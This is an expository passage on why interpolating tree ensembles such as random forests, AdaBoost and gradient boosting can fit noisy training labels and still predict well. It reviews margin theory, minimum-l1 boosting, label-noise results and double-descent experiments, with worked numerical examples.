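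AdaBoost's averaging is less obvious, since each tree depends on the earlier ones. Wyner and colleagues divided the 1,000 trees from the 20-input simulation into ten consecutive blocks of 100. Each block alone fitted all the training labels, so the whole ensemble is a weighted vote of ten interpolating classifiers. The ensemble's departure from the best rule peaked at 14.3% in round 9, then fell to 1.75% by round 100 and 0.08% by round 1,000.

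They also placed a test point 0.1 away from each of the 1,000 noisy training points. The nearest-neighbour rule got all of these wrong. AdaBoost got more of them right as the rounds continued, even after its error on ordinary test points was almost zero. An older explanation of AdaBoost relies instead on margins, which measure how decisively the vote favours the correct label.

In a simulation with both signal and noise, five inputs and 400 training points, AdaBoost fitted the training data within ten rounds. Continuing to 100 rounds lowered its average disagreement with the best rule from 19% to 15%. The errors of its ten blocks had an average correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.81 for blocks of a random forest and 0.92 for blocks of bagged trees. Wyner and colleagues take this as a sign that AdaBoost makes its blocks less alike.

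The comparison is weaker than it looks because the three methods used blocks of 10, 20 and 100 trees, respectively. Averages over larger blocks are more correlated even when the correlation between individual trees is the same. If single trees had a correlation of 0.3 in all three methods, the variance formula would give correlations of 0.81, 0.90 and 0.98 between block averages.

In the same simulation, Wyner and colleagues compared large trees with stumps, which are trees with a single split. Boosted stumps did not reach zero training error, yet after 250 rounds their predictions differed from the best rule on 14.1% of test points, compared with 11.6% for large trees. The interpolating ensemble therefore predicted better, even though the true boundary depends on a simple sum of two inputs. These figures are from one run, but they report the same pattern in repeated runs.

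The noisy labels in real data are unknown, so the researchers added their own by flipping 100 training labels in a set of 5,404 spoken vowels. Test error rose from 9.0% to 10.2% for AdaBoost, from 9.4% to 10.0% for a random forest and from 10.5% to 12.6% for the nearest-neighbour rule. In four of five other data sets, flipping 5% of the labels also raised test error more for the nearest-neighbour rule than for either ensemble. In the fifth, on German credit, it rose as much for the forest as for the nearest-neighbour rule.

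### Which forests have proofs

Arnould, Boyer and Scornet (2023), in *Is interpolation benign for random forest regression?*, study whether several kinds of interpolating forest approach the truth as the data grow, which these simulations don't show. They call a method consistent if its expected excess error goes to zero, so a consistent method that interpolates noisy labels overfits benignly. Their theorems assume that the inputs are uniformly distributed over a d-dimensional unit cube and that each tree uses the whole training set, without resampling.

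| Forest | Where it splits | Fit to the training labels | Excess error as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred | Middle of the cell, random input | Exact only with far more than n² leaves | Does not vanish (theorem) |
| Void-free centred | Same, but ignores empty leaves | One point per leaf on average | Vanishes without noise (theorem) |
| Kernel | Same, but averages over points instead of trees | One point per leaf on average | Vanishes if d > 5 (theorem) |
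| Median | Median of the cell's points, random input | Exact | Vanishes (theorem) |
| Breiman's, no resampling | Chosen using the labels | Exact | Approaches zero (simulation) |

The centred forest fails because of empty leaves. Its splits ignore the data, so when a tree has as many leaves as training points, about 37% of the leaves are empty. The tree predicts zero in those leaves, which shrinks the forest's prediction towards zero by about 37% everywhere. Exact interpolation makes this worse because it requires many more leaves. With 1,024 points, a tree needs more than a million leaves before it is likely to separate them all, and a new input then shares a leaf with a training point in only about 0.1% of trees.

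The kernel forest avoids this by weighting each training point by the number of trees in which it falls in the same leaf as the new input. Empty leaves then have no effect. But many leaves still contain several points, so the forest does not reproduce each label exactly.

Median trees solve both problems. When n is a power of two, log₂ n rounds of halving leave exactly one point in every leaf, so no leaf is empty and the tree interpolates. The leaves shrink as n grows, which removes the bias. Within a leaf there is only one label, so nothing averages out there, and the whole reduction in variance has to come from different trees using different points. Arnould and colleagues prove that this is enough. Their bound on the variance of a forest with infinitely many trees is a constant times

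σ²(log₂ n)^(−(d−1)/2).

For d = 1, the power is zero and the bound does not shrink, which is correct because all the trees are then identical. For d = 5, increasing the sample from 1,024 points to about a million divides the bound by only four.

The rate is slow because the trees can use only a few training points to predict at x. A training point can share a leaf with x only if the box with the two as opposite corners contains no other training point. The number of such points grows only like (log n)^(d−1), so averaging their labels reduces the variance only slowly. If the trees stop splitting slightly earlier, so that each leaf keeps n^α points for some small α, the excess error falls at the much faster rate n^(−α). Interpolation is therefore benign for median forests, but it makes the excess error fall more slowly.

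The forests people use in practice follow Breiman's original algorithm, which chooses splits based on the labels. Their leaves therefore depend on the noise, and the proof for median forests doesn't apply. Arnould and colleagues prove a more limited result for these forests, about the region where every tree uses the same training point, so averaging removes no noise there. If every possible split has some chance of appearing, the expected volume of this region is at most 1/n^(d−1), the same order as the noisy cells in the grid example.

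A shrinking region is necessary for consistency but not sufficient, because outside it the forest could still rely on two or three points and keep a fixed share of the noise. Arnould and colleagues' evidence for consistency is a simulation with forests of 2,000 trees on four test functions. As the sample grew from 1,000 to 50,000 points, the excess error fell towards zero with and without resampling. Results from a finite range of sample sizes cannot rule out a small positive limit, especially if the true convergence rate is logarithmic.

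### What the bootstrap changes

Breiman's standard algorithm grows each tree on a bootstrap sample, which consists of n draws with replacement from the n training points. A given point is missing from a sample with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%. Liu and Mazumder (2025), in *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance*, write the forest's prediction at training point i as approximately

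0.632yᵢ + 0.368μᵢ,

where μᵢ is the average prediction of the trees whose samples missed the point. If the label is 3 and the other trees predict 2 on average, the forest predicts 2.63. A regression forest with bootstrap sampling therefore reproduces most of the noise in each label, but it does not interpolate, although every tree fits its own sample exactly.

Classification is different because the trees vote. In a forest of 500 trees, about 316 are trained on a given point and vote for its label. The standard deviation of that number is about 11, so it almost never falls to 250, half the votes. Wyner and colleagues point out that a classification forest therefore still fits all its training labels with very high probability.

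Bootstrap sampling also makes the trees less alike, but only partly. Suppose there is one input variable and the true function is constant. Each tree then predicts using the nearest point in its own sample. That point is the nearest in the full training set for 63% of trees, the second nearest for 23%, the third nearest for 9%, and so on. The squares of these shares add up to 0.46, so even infinitely many trees have a variance of 0.46σ². The bootstrap therefore roughly halves the variance from noise here, and increasing n does not eliminate the rest.

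### Regularization, pruning or less bias?

Local averaging explains how a forest can tolerate noisy labels. It doesn't by itself explain why random forests usually predict better than bagging, which also averages deep trees but lets every split use any input. Mentch and Zhou (2020), whose argument Liu and Mazumder summarize, attribute the advantage to regularization. When each split can use only some of the inputs, the fitted values respond less to the noise in the labels. They measure the response by the effective degrees of freedom,

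(1/σ²) Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ),

where ŷᵢ is the fitted value for label yᵢ. If this explanation is right, forests should have their largest advantage when the data are noisy.

Liu and Mazumder first reproduced that pattern on two standard test functions with five inputs. They varied the signal-to-noise ratio (the variance of the true function divided by σ²) from 0.042 to 6, and the advantage of forests over bagging grew as the ratio fell. They then limited the number of leaves in bagged trees until the ensemble had the same degrees of freedom as the forest. These ensembles predicted no better than ordinary bagging at any signal-to-noise ratio, so fewer degrees of freedom cannot fully explain the forest's advantage.

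The measure also doesn't distinguish among forests that interpolate exactly. In these forests ŷᵢ = yᵢ, so the degrees of freedom equal n regardless of how many inputs each split may use.

Goulet Coulombe (2020) proposes in *To Bag is to Prune* that a random forest prunes itself. Suppose a tree has found all the real structure and reached a group of six points whose labels, 3, 1, 1, 3, 1 and 3, differ only by noise. A well-pruned tree would stop there and predict their mean, 2, while a fully grown tree keeps splitting and predicts either 1 or 3 for a new input. But if these later splits are random enough that each of the six labels is equally likely, the average over many trees is again 2. Fitting the noise leaves the useful early splits intact because the algorithm never revises them.

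Ordinary linear regression lacks this protection because adding a useless feature changes all the coefficients. In one of Goulet Coulombe's simulations, 10 features matter and the analyst adds more and more useless ones. Averaging helps much more when the algorithm fits the features one at a time without changing earlier coefficients. Past the point of exact fit, averages of ordinary least-squares fits have errors orders of magnitude larger than averages of these one-at-a-time fits. This supports the idea that good prediction depends on how the algorithm builds each model, not only on averaging.

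A second set of simulations varied tree depth on five test functions with 400 training points. As depth increased, the accuracy of a single tree generally rose and then fell, while the accuracy of a forest did not fall. The forest's accuracy curve ran parallel to that of an ideal ensemble in which each tree had its own fresh sample. Local averaging predicts the same result, so the depth experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

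Goulet Coulombe objects that Wyner and colleagues do not explain why the effect of noise stays local, and argues that greedy splitting is the reason. However, median trees choose their splits without using the labels, and the theorem for median forests shows that their noise still averages out. Recursive splitting with enough variety can therefore make interpolation benign without greedy optimization, though greedy splits may still matter for accuracy on realistic amounts of data.

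Self-pruning is also imperfect in practice. On a data set of forest fires, Goulet Coulombe's default random forest had a test R² of −0.11, which is worse than predicting the mean, while a pruned tree had 0.00. Liu and Mazumder cite other work in which shallower trees improved forests when the signal was weak.

Their own explanation is that random forests can reduce bias as well as variance, contrary to a standard textbook's statement that the gain comes only from variance. They simulate

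Y = X₁ − 1(0.6 ≤ X₂ ≤ 0.65) + ε,

with both inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second term lowers Y by 1 in a narrow band that contains 5% of the points. Ignoring noise, the first split on X₁ reduces the mean squared error by 0.0625, while the best split on X₂ reduces it by only 0.00375. A greedy tree therefore prefers X₁ for about three levels, which cuts the square into eight strips. With 500 training points, each strip then has only about three points in the band, too few to locate it reliably. If each split must use a randomly chosen input, many trees split on X₂ early, while they still have enough data to find the band.

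At a signal-to-noise ratio of 6, the test error was 0.047 for bagging and 0.029 for the forest. Over 500 repetitions, the forest had a lower squared bias than bagging (0.0024 versus 0.0053) and a lower variance (0.0049 versus 0.0084). At a ratio of 0.042, the forest's test error was only about 1% lower (2.722 versus 2.759).

On this function, the forest's advantage grows with the signal, whereas on the two standard functions it shrinks. Regularization cannot explain that growth, and the bias figures show that the forest also reduces bias. But Liu and Mazumder designed the function to hide a pattern from greedy trees, so the result doesn't show how often forests reduce bias on real data. Both explanations can be true, and which one matters more depends on the noise and on whether strong inputs hide weaker ones.

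### Noise that a model stores but does not use

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) uses information theory to describe what benign interpolators have in common. For classification, the stored information is what the trained model reveals about the training labels beyond what the inputs reveal. An interpolating model reproduces every label, so it stores all the label noise. With n training points, this amounts to n times the average uncertainty of a label given its input. The amount is the same for good and bad interpolators, so it cannot explain why some predict better.

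The expressed information V(x) measures how much the prediction at a new input x depends on the training sample. Imagine retraining the model on many fresh samples. With two classes, let π be the share of retrained models that depart from the most common prediction at x. Then

V(x) = −π log₂ π − (1 − π) log₂(1 − π).

The entropy of the prediction at a point x is zero if all samples lead to the same prediction and one bit if the predictions split evenly between the two classes. If the more common prediction is also the best one, the excess error at x is exactly |2η − 1|π, where η is the true probability of the first class at x and π is the fraction of samples that lead to the less common prediction. If the more common prediction is not the best one, the excess error is |2η − 1|(1 − π).

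Nikolaou compares several learners on 4,096 examples, each with one informative feature and 16 irrelevant binary features. The labels depend on the informative feature and are wrong 15% of the time on average. All the learners in the table fit the labels as closely as the data allow, and each stores about 2,437 bits of label noise.

| Learner | Expressed information | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
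| Random forest | 0.045 bits | 0.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 bits | 6.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 bits | 12.5% |
| Single full tree | 0.660 bits | 13.1% |

If these values were the same at every input, the forest's prediction would change in about one training sample in 200, and the single tree's in about one in six. The forest's expressed information also fell as the training sample grew from 256 to 4,096 examples, but Nikolaou does not prove that it vanishes for random forests in general. The measure is closely related to variance, so it identifies stable predictions but does not explain how the trees produce them.

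The paper does prove what averaging does in an ideal case. Take a majority vote of B copies of a learner, each trained on its own independent sample, with B odd. The vote has the same most common prediction as a single copy, and it departs from that prediction with probability at most

exp(−2B(½ − π)²).

For π = 0.17 and 25 copies, the bound is 0.4%. Voting removes almost all of the error due to noise where the most common prediction is right, but it makes a mistake nearly certain where that prediction is wrong.

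Bagging does not meet the theorem's independence condition, because all its bootstrap samples come from one training set. Nikolaou notes that bagging therefore gains less, and that choosing each split from a random subset of the features partly restores independence. In the variance formula, the theorem covers ρ = 0, while real forests have a positive ρ, which puts a floor on their variance. In Nikolaou's example, forests trained on different samples disagreed on 1.4% of inputs, and forests grown from the same sample with different random seeds disagreed on 0.6%. More trees would remove the disagreement between seeds, but not the disagreement that comes from the training data.

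## Does boosting overfit once the training error reaches zero?

In boosting, unlike in a random forest, adding trees makes the model fit the training labels more closely, because each new tree is trained to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones. A boosted model is overparameterized if it has more trees than it needs to fit every training label. According to the textbook account, the extra trees should make its predictions worse.

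### AdaBoost on ten examples

AdaBoost gives every training example a weight, and the weights add up to one. In round t it fits a tree h_t to the weighted examples, whose labels are +1 or −1, and computes ε_t, the total weight of the examples that the tree gets wrong. The tree then receives a vote of

α_t = ½ ln((1 − ε_t)/ε_t),

which is large for an accurate tree and zero for one that does no better than guessing. AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each mistake by exp(α_t) and every other weight by exp(−α_t), and rescales them to add up to one. The final prediction is the sign of α₁h₁(x) + α₂h₂(x) + ….

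Suppose there are ten examples with a weight of 0.1 each, and the first tree gets three of them wrong. Then ε₁ = 0.3 and α₁ = 0.42. After rescaling, each mistake has a weight of 0.167 and each other example 0.071. The three mistakes now hold exactly half the total weight, so the same tree would be useless in the next round. Let the second tree get three different examples wrong (α₂ = 0.65) and the third tree the remaining four (α₃ = 0.75):

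| Examples | Weight in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Margin after 3 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 that tree 1 gets wrong | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.106 | 0.065 | 0.54 |
| 3 that tree 2 gets wrong | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.167 | 0.102 | 0.29 |
| 4 that tree 3 gets wrong | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.045 | 0.125 | 0.18 |

The margin is the vote for the correct label minus the vote for the wrong one, divided by the total vote. All ten margins are positive, so the training error is already zero, although each tree alone makes three or four mistakes. But the weights for round 4 are still unequal, because AdaBoost gives more weight to examples with smaller margins even when it classifies every training example correctly.

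### The margin explanation

Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, ran AdaBoost on a standard letter-recognition data set with C4.5, a decision-tree algorithm. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. Five boosted trees fitted the training data perfectly and had a test error of 8.4%. With 1,000 trees, the model had more than two million nodes, and its test error had fallen to 3.1%. Drucker and Cortes, Quinlan, and Breiman had already seen similar error curves.

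The theory of the time predicted the opposite. An early bound by Freund and Schapire allowed the test error to exceed the training error by an amount of order √(Td/n), where T is the number of trees and d is the VC dimension of a single tree (the largest number of points that such trees can label in every possible way). Schapire and colleagues replaced it with a bound that does not involve T. With high probability, for every threshold θ > 0, the test error is at most

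(share of training examples with margin ≤ θ) + a term of order √(d/(nθ²)),

ignoring logarithms.

The proof replaces the large ensemble with a smaller one. It draws N trees at random, in proportion to their votes, and gives each an equal vote. On an example with a large margin, the smaller ensemble almost certainly makes the same prediction as the full one, so the full ensemble is no more complex than N trees. The proof uses N = (4/θ²) ln(n/ln M), where n is the number of examples and M is the number of possible trees. For θ = 0.5, 16,000 examples and a million possible trees, N is 113, whether the full ensemble has 1,000 trees or 100,000.

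On the letter data, 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5 after five rounds, and none did after 100. This fits a second theorem in the paper. If every tree's weighted error stays below ½ − γ for some fixed γ > 0, the share of examples with margins below a small enough θ falls exponentially with the number of rounds.

Schapire and colleagues call their bounds very loose, since they become meaningful only with tens of thousands of examples. Later work has tightened them. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) gives the first asymptotically tight margin bound for finite sets of base classifiers. Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, proves that after at least ln(n)/γ² rounds AdaBoost's test error is at most of order

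d ln(nγ²/d)/(nγ²) + ln(1/δ)/n

with probability 1 − δ, and an earlier lower bound matches this. The number of rounds does not appear, so under these conditions running AdaBoost for longer does not weaken the guarantee.

However, the conditions leave out noisy labels. With d and γ fixed, Høgsgaard's bound goes to zero as n grows, but no classifier can have a test error below the rate of label noise. If the labels are noisy, γ therefore cannot stay fixed, and the trees' accuracy must approach chance on some weightings of the training data. The theorem explains why extra trees can be harmless when the labels are nearly clean, but it does not explain benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels and still predicts well.

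### Breiman's counterexample

If large margins cause good predictions, an algorithm that makes them larger should predict better. Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, tested this with an algorithm called arc-gv. It differs from AdaBoost only in each tree's vote, which is

α_t = ½ ln((1 − ε_t)/ε_t) − ½ ln((1 + ρ_t)/(1 − ρ_t)),

where ρ_t is the smallest margin of any training example so far. With good enough trees, the smallest margin converges to the largest value possible. Breiman found that arc-gv had higher margins than AdaBoost but usually a higher test error as well, and concluded that the margin explanation was incomplete.

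Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment with 500 rounds and, like Breiman, gave every tree 16 leaves. Each cell gives AdaBoost first and arc-gv second:

| Data set | Test error | Smallest margin | Average tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.5%, 3.0% | 0.61, 0.64 | 7.9, 9.7 |
| Ionosphere | 3.5%, 7.7% | 0.77, 0.97 | 7.2, 8.9 |
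| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.0%, 1.8% | 0.88, 0.95 | 7.4, 7.5 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.0%, 2.4% | 0.49, 0.53 | 6.7, 7.4 |
| Splice (DNA) | 3.2%, 3.5% | 0.42, 0.46 | 6.7, 7.1 |

They confirmed Breiman's result but noticed that arc-gv's trees were deeper. There are many more ways to arrange 16 leaves in a deep tree than in a shallow one, so arc-gv's trees came from a larger class, and the margin bound gets worse as that class grows. The individual arc-gv trees also had a larger gap between training and test error on all five data sets.

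To keep complexity fixed, Reyzin and Schapire then used stumps, which have only one split. After 100 rounds, arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on three of the five data sets, but AdaBoost had the higher average margin on all five and the lower test error on four.

The reply shows that Breiman's result does not contradict the bound, but it does not establish that depth caused the difference. On the digits 1 and 7, the two algorithms' trees had almost the same depth, yet arc-gv's error was nearly twice as high. *On the Insufficiency of the Large Margins Theory* (2019) also reports that one can improve an ensemble's margins at fixed complexity without improving its test performance.

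### Gradient boosting has small margins

Most boosting software now uses gradient boosting. For squared-error regression, it starts from a constant prediction, fits a small tree to the residuals, adds a fraction η of that tree's output, and repeats. The fraction η is the learning rate. Suppose a flat costs 300,000, the current prediction is 260,000 and η = 0.1. A leaf that contains only this flat moves the prediction to 264,000, and after 44 such rounds less than 1% of the original gap is left. For other losses, each tree fits the negative gradient, which is the change in the predictions that lowers the loss fastest. AdaBoost does the same with the exponential loss exp(−yf(x)), where f(x) is the weighted vote.

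*Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting* (Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen, 2020) compared AdaBoost with LightGBM, a widely used gradient-boosting program, on a forest-cover data set. LightGBM had much smaller margins, which shrank further as training continued, but its test error was slightly lower.

The reason is that most LightGBM trees barely change the prediction at most points. When each tree's predictions were scaled so that the largest had size 1, only about one in 5,000 exceeded 0.95 in size. If the first tree predicts 1 at some point and all later trees predict 0 there, the point's margin after t equally weighted trees is 1/t, although its prediction never changes. Grønlund and colleagues prove a refined bound that accounts for the size of the trees' predictions. In an idealized case where just one of 100 trees votes on each training point, the bound's complexity term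 shrinks from a multiple of 100² to a multiple of 100. Margins are therefore part of the explanation, but the size of the trees' predictions also matters.

### Small steps and the ℓ1 norm

Another approach is to ask which exact fit boosting reaches. Suppose the possible trees are fixed in advance, so that each is a feature in a linear model with p coefficients. In each round, boosting finds the feature most correlated with the residuals, which is the one that lowers the error fastest, and changes its coefficient by a small amount η. This adds at most η to the sum of the absolute coefficients, called the ℓ1 norm, so the norm is at most kη after k rounds.

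Gradient descent changes all the coefficients at once, in proportion to their correlations, and so reaches the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean (ℓ2) norm. For the earlier training point with features (1, 2) and label 5, the second feature always has twice the correlation of the first, so boosting from zero changes only the second coefficient and ends at (0, 2.5). Gradient descent ends at (1, 2). The boosting solution has the smaller ℓ1 norm (2.5 versus 3), and the gradient-descent solution has the smaller squared ℓ2 norm (5 versus 6.25).

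The minimum-ℓ2 fit can spread noise over thousands of weak features, where it does little damage. The minimum-ℓ1 fit generally uses at most n features, so it concentrates the noise in a few large coefficients.

### When does ℓ2-boosting overfit benignly?

Su, Li and Liu (2026), in *When Does $\ell_2$-Boosting Overfit Benignly?*, calculate how much damage this does. (The "ℓ2" in the name refers to the squared-error loss, not the norm.) They let the step size go to zero and run boosting until it fits the data exactly, which gives the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator. Their first theorem assumes independent standard Gaussian features and labels that are pure noise with variance σ², so the best prediction is always zero. If p/n grows without bound, the expected excess error is of order

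σ²/ln(p/n).

If p/n stays fixed, the excess error stays at a constant multiple of σ².

In the limit, the fit behaves as if every feature had a standard normal score g and received a nonzero coefficient only when |g| exceeds a threshold κ. The threshold is set by p · P(|g| > κ) = n, so that exactly n features pass. For large p/n, κ² is about 2 ln(p/n). The selected scores exceed κ by only about 1/κ, with a mean square of about 2/κ², which gives the logarithmic rate. Solving these equations without the approximations gives:

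| Features per example | Excess error, minimum ℓ1 | Excess error, minimum ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45σ² | 0.11σ² |
| 100 | 0.23σ² | 0.010σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.15σ² | 0.001σ² |

Reducing the excess error to 0.01σ² takes about 100 features per example with the ℓ2 norm and more than 10⁴⁰ with the ℓ1 norm. Su and colleagues describe this as a failure of benign overfitting "at the linear rate". The overfitting is still benign by the usual definition, because the excess error vanishes as p/n grows without bound, but no realistic data set would have enough features per example to show this.

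Their second theorem adds a few strong features that carry a sparse signal. The excess error again vanishes if the number of equally weak features, r, grows faster than n, but only at the rate σ²/ln(r/n). In the earlier case, with 100 examples, five strong features and 10,000 weak ones, fitting the noise through the weak features would add roughly a quarter of σ² to the error, compared with 0.01σ² for the minimum-ℓ2 fit. Weak features with unequal variances remain an open problem.

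Liang and Sur (2020) had earlier developed a theory of this kind for classification in *A Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotic Theory for Boosting and Minimum-ℓ1-Norm Interpolated Classifiers*. In that setting, boosting with small steps leads to the largest margin relative to the ℓ1 norm.

The Gaussian assumption may matter for trees, whose outputs are often +1 or −1. Su and colleagues simulated random-sign features with n = 800 and up to 30 features per example, found the same logarithmic decay, and called it universal. But Barzilai and Shamir's counterexample, in which the excess error grows with n, also has random-sign features. Their proof requires a suitable noise distribution and more than 2n · 2ⁿ features, enough for every pattern of signs across the training examples to appear. The fit then minimizes the largest residual left by the strong features instead of the average squared residual,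 so it is very sensitive to extreme noise. With 800 examples, the proof would require more than 10²⁴⁰ features, so it doesn't contradict the simulation, but it does show that the logarithmic decay isn't universal.

The link to real boosted trees is more tentative because real algorithms build their trees from the data. Su and colleagues trained XGBoost, another gradient-boosting program, to fit pure noise exactly with trees of depth two. The model's excess error stayed high as features were added, and a line in 1/ln(p/n) explained 84% of its variation, compared with 99.97% for exact minimum-ℓ1 fits. The high error supports their argument, but such a line would fit many slowly falling curves about as well.

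These results are consistent with the simulations in which Wyner and colleagues found that interpolating AdaBoost came very close to the best rule, because those simulations measured classification error. Classification error depends only on the sign of the vote, which can be right even when the vote is some distance from its ideal value, while squared error increases with that distance.

### Noisy labels and early stopping

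Label noise can also harm boosting before it fits the training data. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) restates Long and Servedio's theorem, which covers every boosting method that minimizes a convex, decreasing function of yf(x), including AdaBoost and its logistic variant, LogitBoost. For any rate of random label flips between 0 and ½, there is a data set that a weighted vote could classify perfectly without the flips, but on which minimizing the loss with the flips does no better than guessing.

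Freund's *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) uses a concrete version with 21 features, each equal to +1 or −1:

- In a quarter of the examples, all 21 features match the label.
- In another quarter, the first 11 match and the last 10 do not.
- In the remaining half, a random 5 of the first 11 and a random 6 of the last 10 match.

An equal vote of all 21 features classifies every example correctly. If each of the first 11 features instead gets weight a and each of the last 10 gets weight b, the three kinds of example have scores yf(x) of 11a + 10b, 11a − 10b and 2b − a, where y is the true label. When 10% of the labels are flipped, the logistic loss is smallest at about a = 0.19 and b = 0.08. The third score is then −0.03, so the vote misclassifies every example of the third kind, which is half of all examples.

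Equal votes fail here because they would give a flipped example of the first kind a score of −21a, where a convex loss is large. The votes therefore have to stay small, so the second kind of example gets a clearly positive score only if a is well above b.

With only 21 coefficients, this model cannot fit the flipped labels, so the example shows sensitivity to noise, not harm from interpolation. The example also depends on combining a fixed set of simple features. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects descriptions of the theorem from other papers, several of which omit that restriction and say that noise defeats convex boosting in general. Still, *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) calls AdaBoost's sensitivity to random label noise well documented, and presents experiments in which BrownBoost, which uses a non-convex loss, performs better under such noise.

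A common remedy is to stop early. Users of gradient boosting typically hold out some data and stop adding trees when the error on it no longer improves. Su and colleagues show why this helps in a simulation with 800 examples, 1,600 features and five nonzero coefficients. Test error fell while boosting was finding the five real features, then rose as it fitted the noise. They propose stopping when the largest correlation between a feature and the residuals falls to

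2σ√(2c ln p / n), with c slightly above 1,

which is twice the level that noise alone would be likely to produce. In the simulation this rule did as well as cross-validation, even when they estimated σ from the data. Their guarantee of the best possible error rate also requires the ℓ1 norm at the stopping time to be at most a constant multiple of the true one, which they assume and do not prove.

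Because users usually stop early, the accuracy of gradient boosting in practice is weak evidence that interpolation is harmless.

### Boosted trees in 2026

Boosted trees were long the standard choice for tabular data, but tabular foundation models now beat them on many benchmarks. These models are neural networks pretrained on a huge number of tables. They take a new training table as input and predict the missing labels directly.

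*TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on one such model, evaluates it on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 data sets with up to 100,000 rows. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the June 2026 leaderboard for the 36 smaller data sets. TabPFN-3 has an Elo rating of 1,642 there, compared with 1,389 for the best boosted-tree entry, a tuned ensemble of LightGBM models. This gap implies that TabPFN-3 should win about 81% of direct comparisons between the two. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports a win rate of about 83% for foundation models on TabBench V2, which has 189 classification tasks, though the company that runs this benchmark also sells such models.

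Boosted trees are still competitive where computing power or time for tuning is limited. On the leaderboard, they are listed as running on ordinary processors, while the foundation models are listed with graphics processors. According to *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026), the boosted-tree program CatBoost performs very well without tuning.

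## How should the complexity of a tree ensemble be counted?

Adding trees makes a boosted model, but not a random forest, fit the training data more closely. The number of trees, or the total number of leaves, therefore measures different things in the two kinds of ensemble. This matters because the best-known evidence that tree ensembles keep improving after they fit the training data exactly is a plot of test error against model size.

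### The double-descent experiments

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) reported double descent for neural networks, random forests and boosting. They proposed that the textbook U-shaped test-error curve is only the first part of a longer curve that peaks at the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly.

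For the forests they used 10,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels and one of ten labels. Each split could use a random 28 of the pixels. They first raised the maximum number of leaves in a single tree until it fitted the training data. Such a tree can have at most 10,000 leaves, one per image, so they enlarged the model further by averaging more and more fully grown trees. They turned off bootstrap sampling so that every tree would interpolate. The squared test error fell and then rose as the single tree grew, and fell again once they began adding trees. Runs with bootstrap sampling gave similar curves. The initial U shape was less apparent when they counted misclassified images instead.

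For boosting, they limited each tree to ten leaves and used a high learning rate of 0.85 to reach an exact fit quickly. They added trees until the model interpolated, then averaged several independently boosted models. The test error again fell twice, but the pattern was less clear at a learning rate of 0.1.

Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to smoothness. A larger class of models contains more functions that fit the data exactly, and some of them are smoother. Averaging jagged interpolating trees also gives a smoother function that still interpolates. They call their measure of forest size "hybrid" because it counts leaves up to the threshold and trees after it.

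### Two ways to add leaves

That hybrid measure is the target of Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*. They reproduced the curves and then varied leaves and trees separately. With the number of trees fixed, test error followed a U or an L shape as the trees grew. With tree size fixed, it fell and levelled off as trees were added. Neither change alone produced a second descent.

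A simple model shows how joining the two curves creates a peak. Suppose that a tree with L leaves, fitted to 1,000 examples, has a squared bias of 20σ²/L and a variance of σ²L/1,000. Suppose also that averaging removes all of the variance except 0.05σ², which the trees share. The excess error then depends on when the analyst stops growing trees and starts adding them:

| Total leaves | Grow one tree to 1,000 leaves, then add trees | Grow one tree to 100 leaves, then add trees |
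|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30σ² | 0.30σ² |
| 500 | 0.54σ² | 0.26σ² |
| 1,000 | 1.02σ² | 0.26σ² |
| 2,000 | 0.55σ² | 0.25σ² |
| 10,000 | 0.17σ² | 0.25σ² |
| 100,000 | 0.08σ² | 0.25σ² |

The peak in the middle column disappears if the analyst switches earlier. Curth and colleagues moved and removed the peak in real data the same way. They also obtained second descents in models that never reached zero training error, so crossing the interpolation threshold cannot have caused the descent in these experiments. But in the table, the route with the peak ends at the lowest error, because fully grown trees have little bias and averaging removes most of their variance.

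They extend the argument to linear regression, where the variance also peaks at the threshold. With more features than examples, the minimum-norm fit is the same as ordinary least squares on n features built from the principal directions of the training inputs. Adding features beyond n therefore improves these n combinations, but the labels still determine only n coefficients. The objection is weaker here because the switch follows from the minimum-norm rule as the analyst adds features, whereas in the tree experiments the researchers chose when to switch.

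### Counting by smoothing weights

Many methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels,

s₁(x)y₁ + … + s_n(x)y_n,

and statisticians call them smoothers. In a tree, every label in the same leaf as x has an equal weight and all the others have weight zero. A forest averages these weights over its trees. Curth and colleagues define the effective number of parameters at m inputs x₁, …, x_m as

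p_eff = (n/m) Σⱼ [s₁(xⱼ)² + … + s_n(xⱼ)²].

Averaging the k nearest labels gives p_eff = n/k. Ordinary least squares with p < n features has p_eff = p at the training inputs.

A fully grown tree puts all the weight on one label, so p_eff = n. In the earlier forest, 20 training points each share a leaf with a new input in 5% of the trees. With 10,000 training examples, the expected p_eff at that input is 10,000 for one tree, 1,450 for ten trees and about 600 for 100 trees, and it approaches 500 as the forest grows. The total number of leaves rises from 10,000 for one tree to a million for 100 trees, and keeps growing as trees are added. At a training input, every tree uses that input's own label, so p_eff stays at 10,000. The benefit of averaging therefore appears only when p_eff is computed at new inputs.

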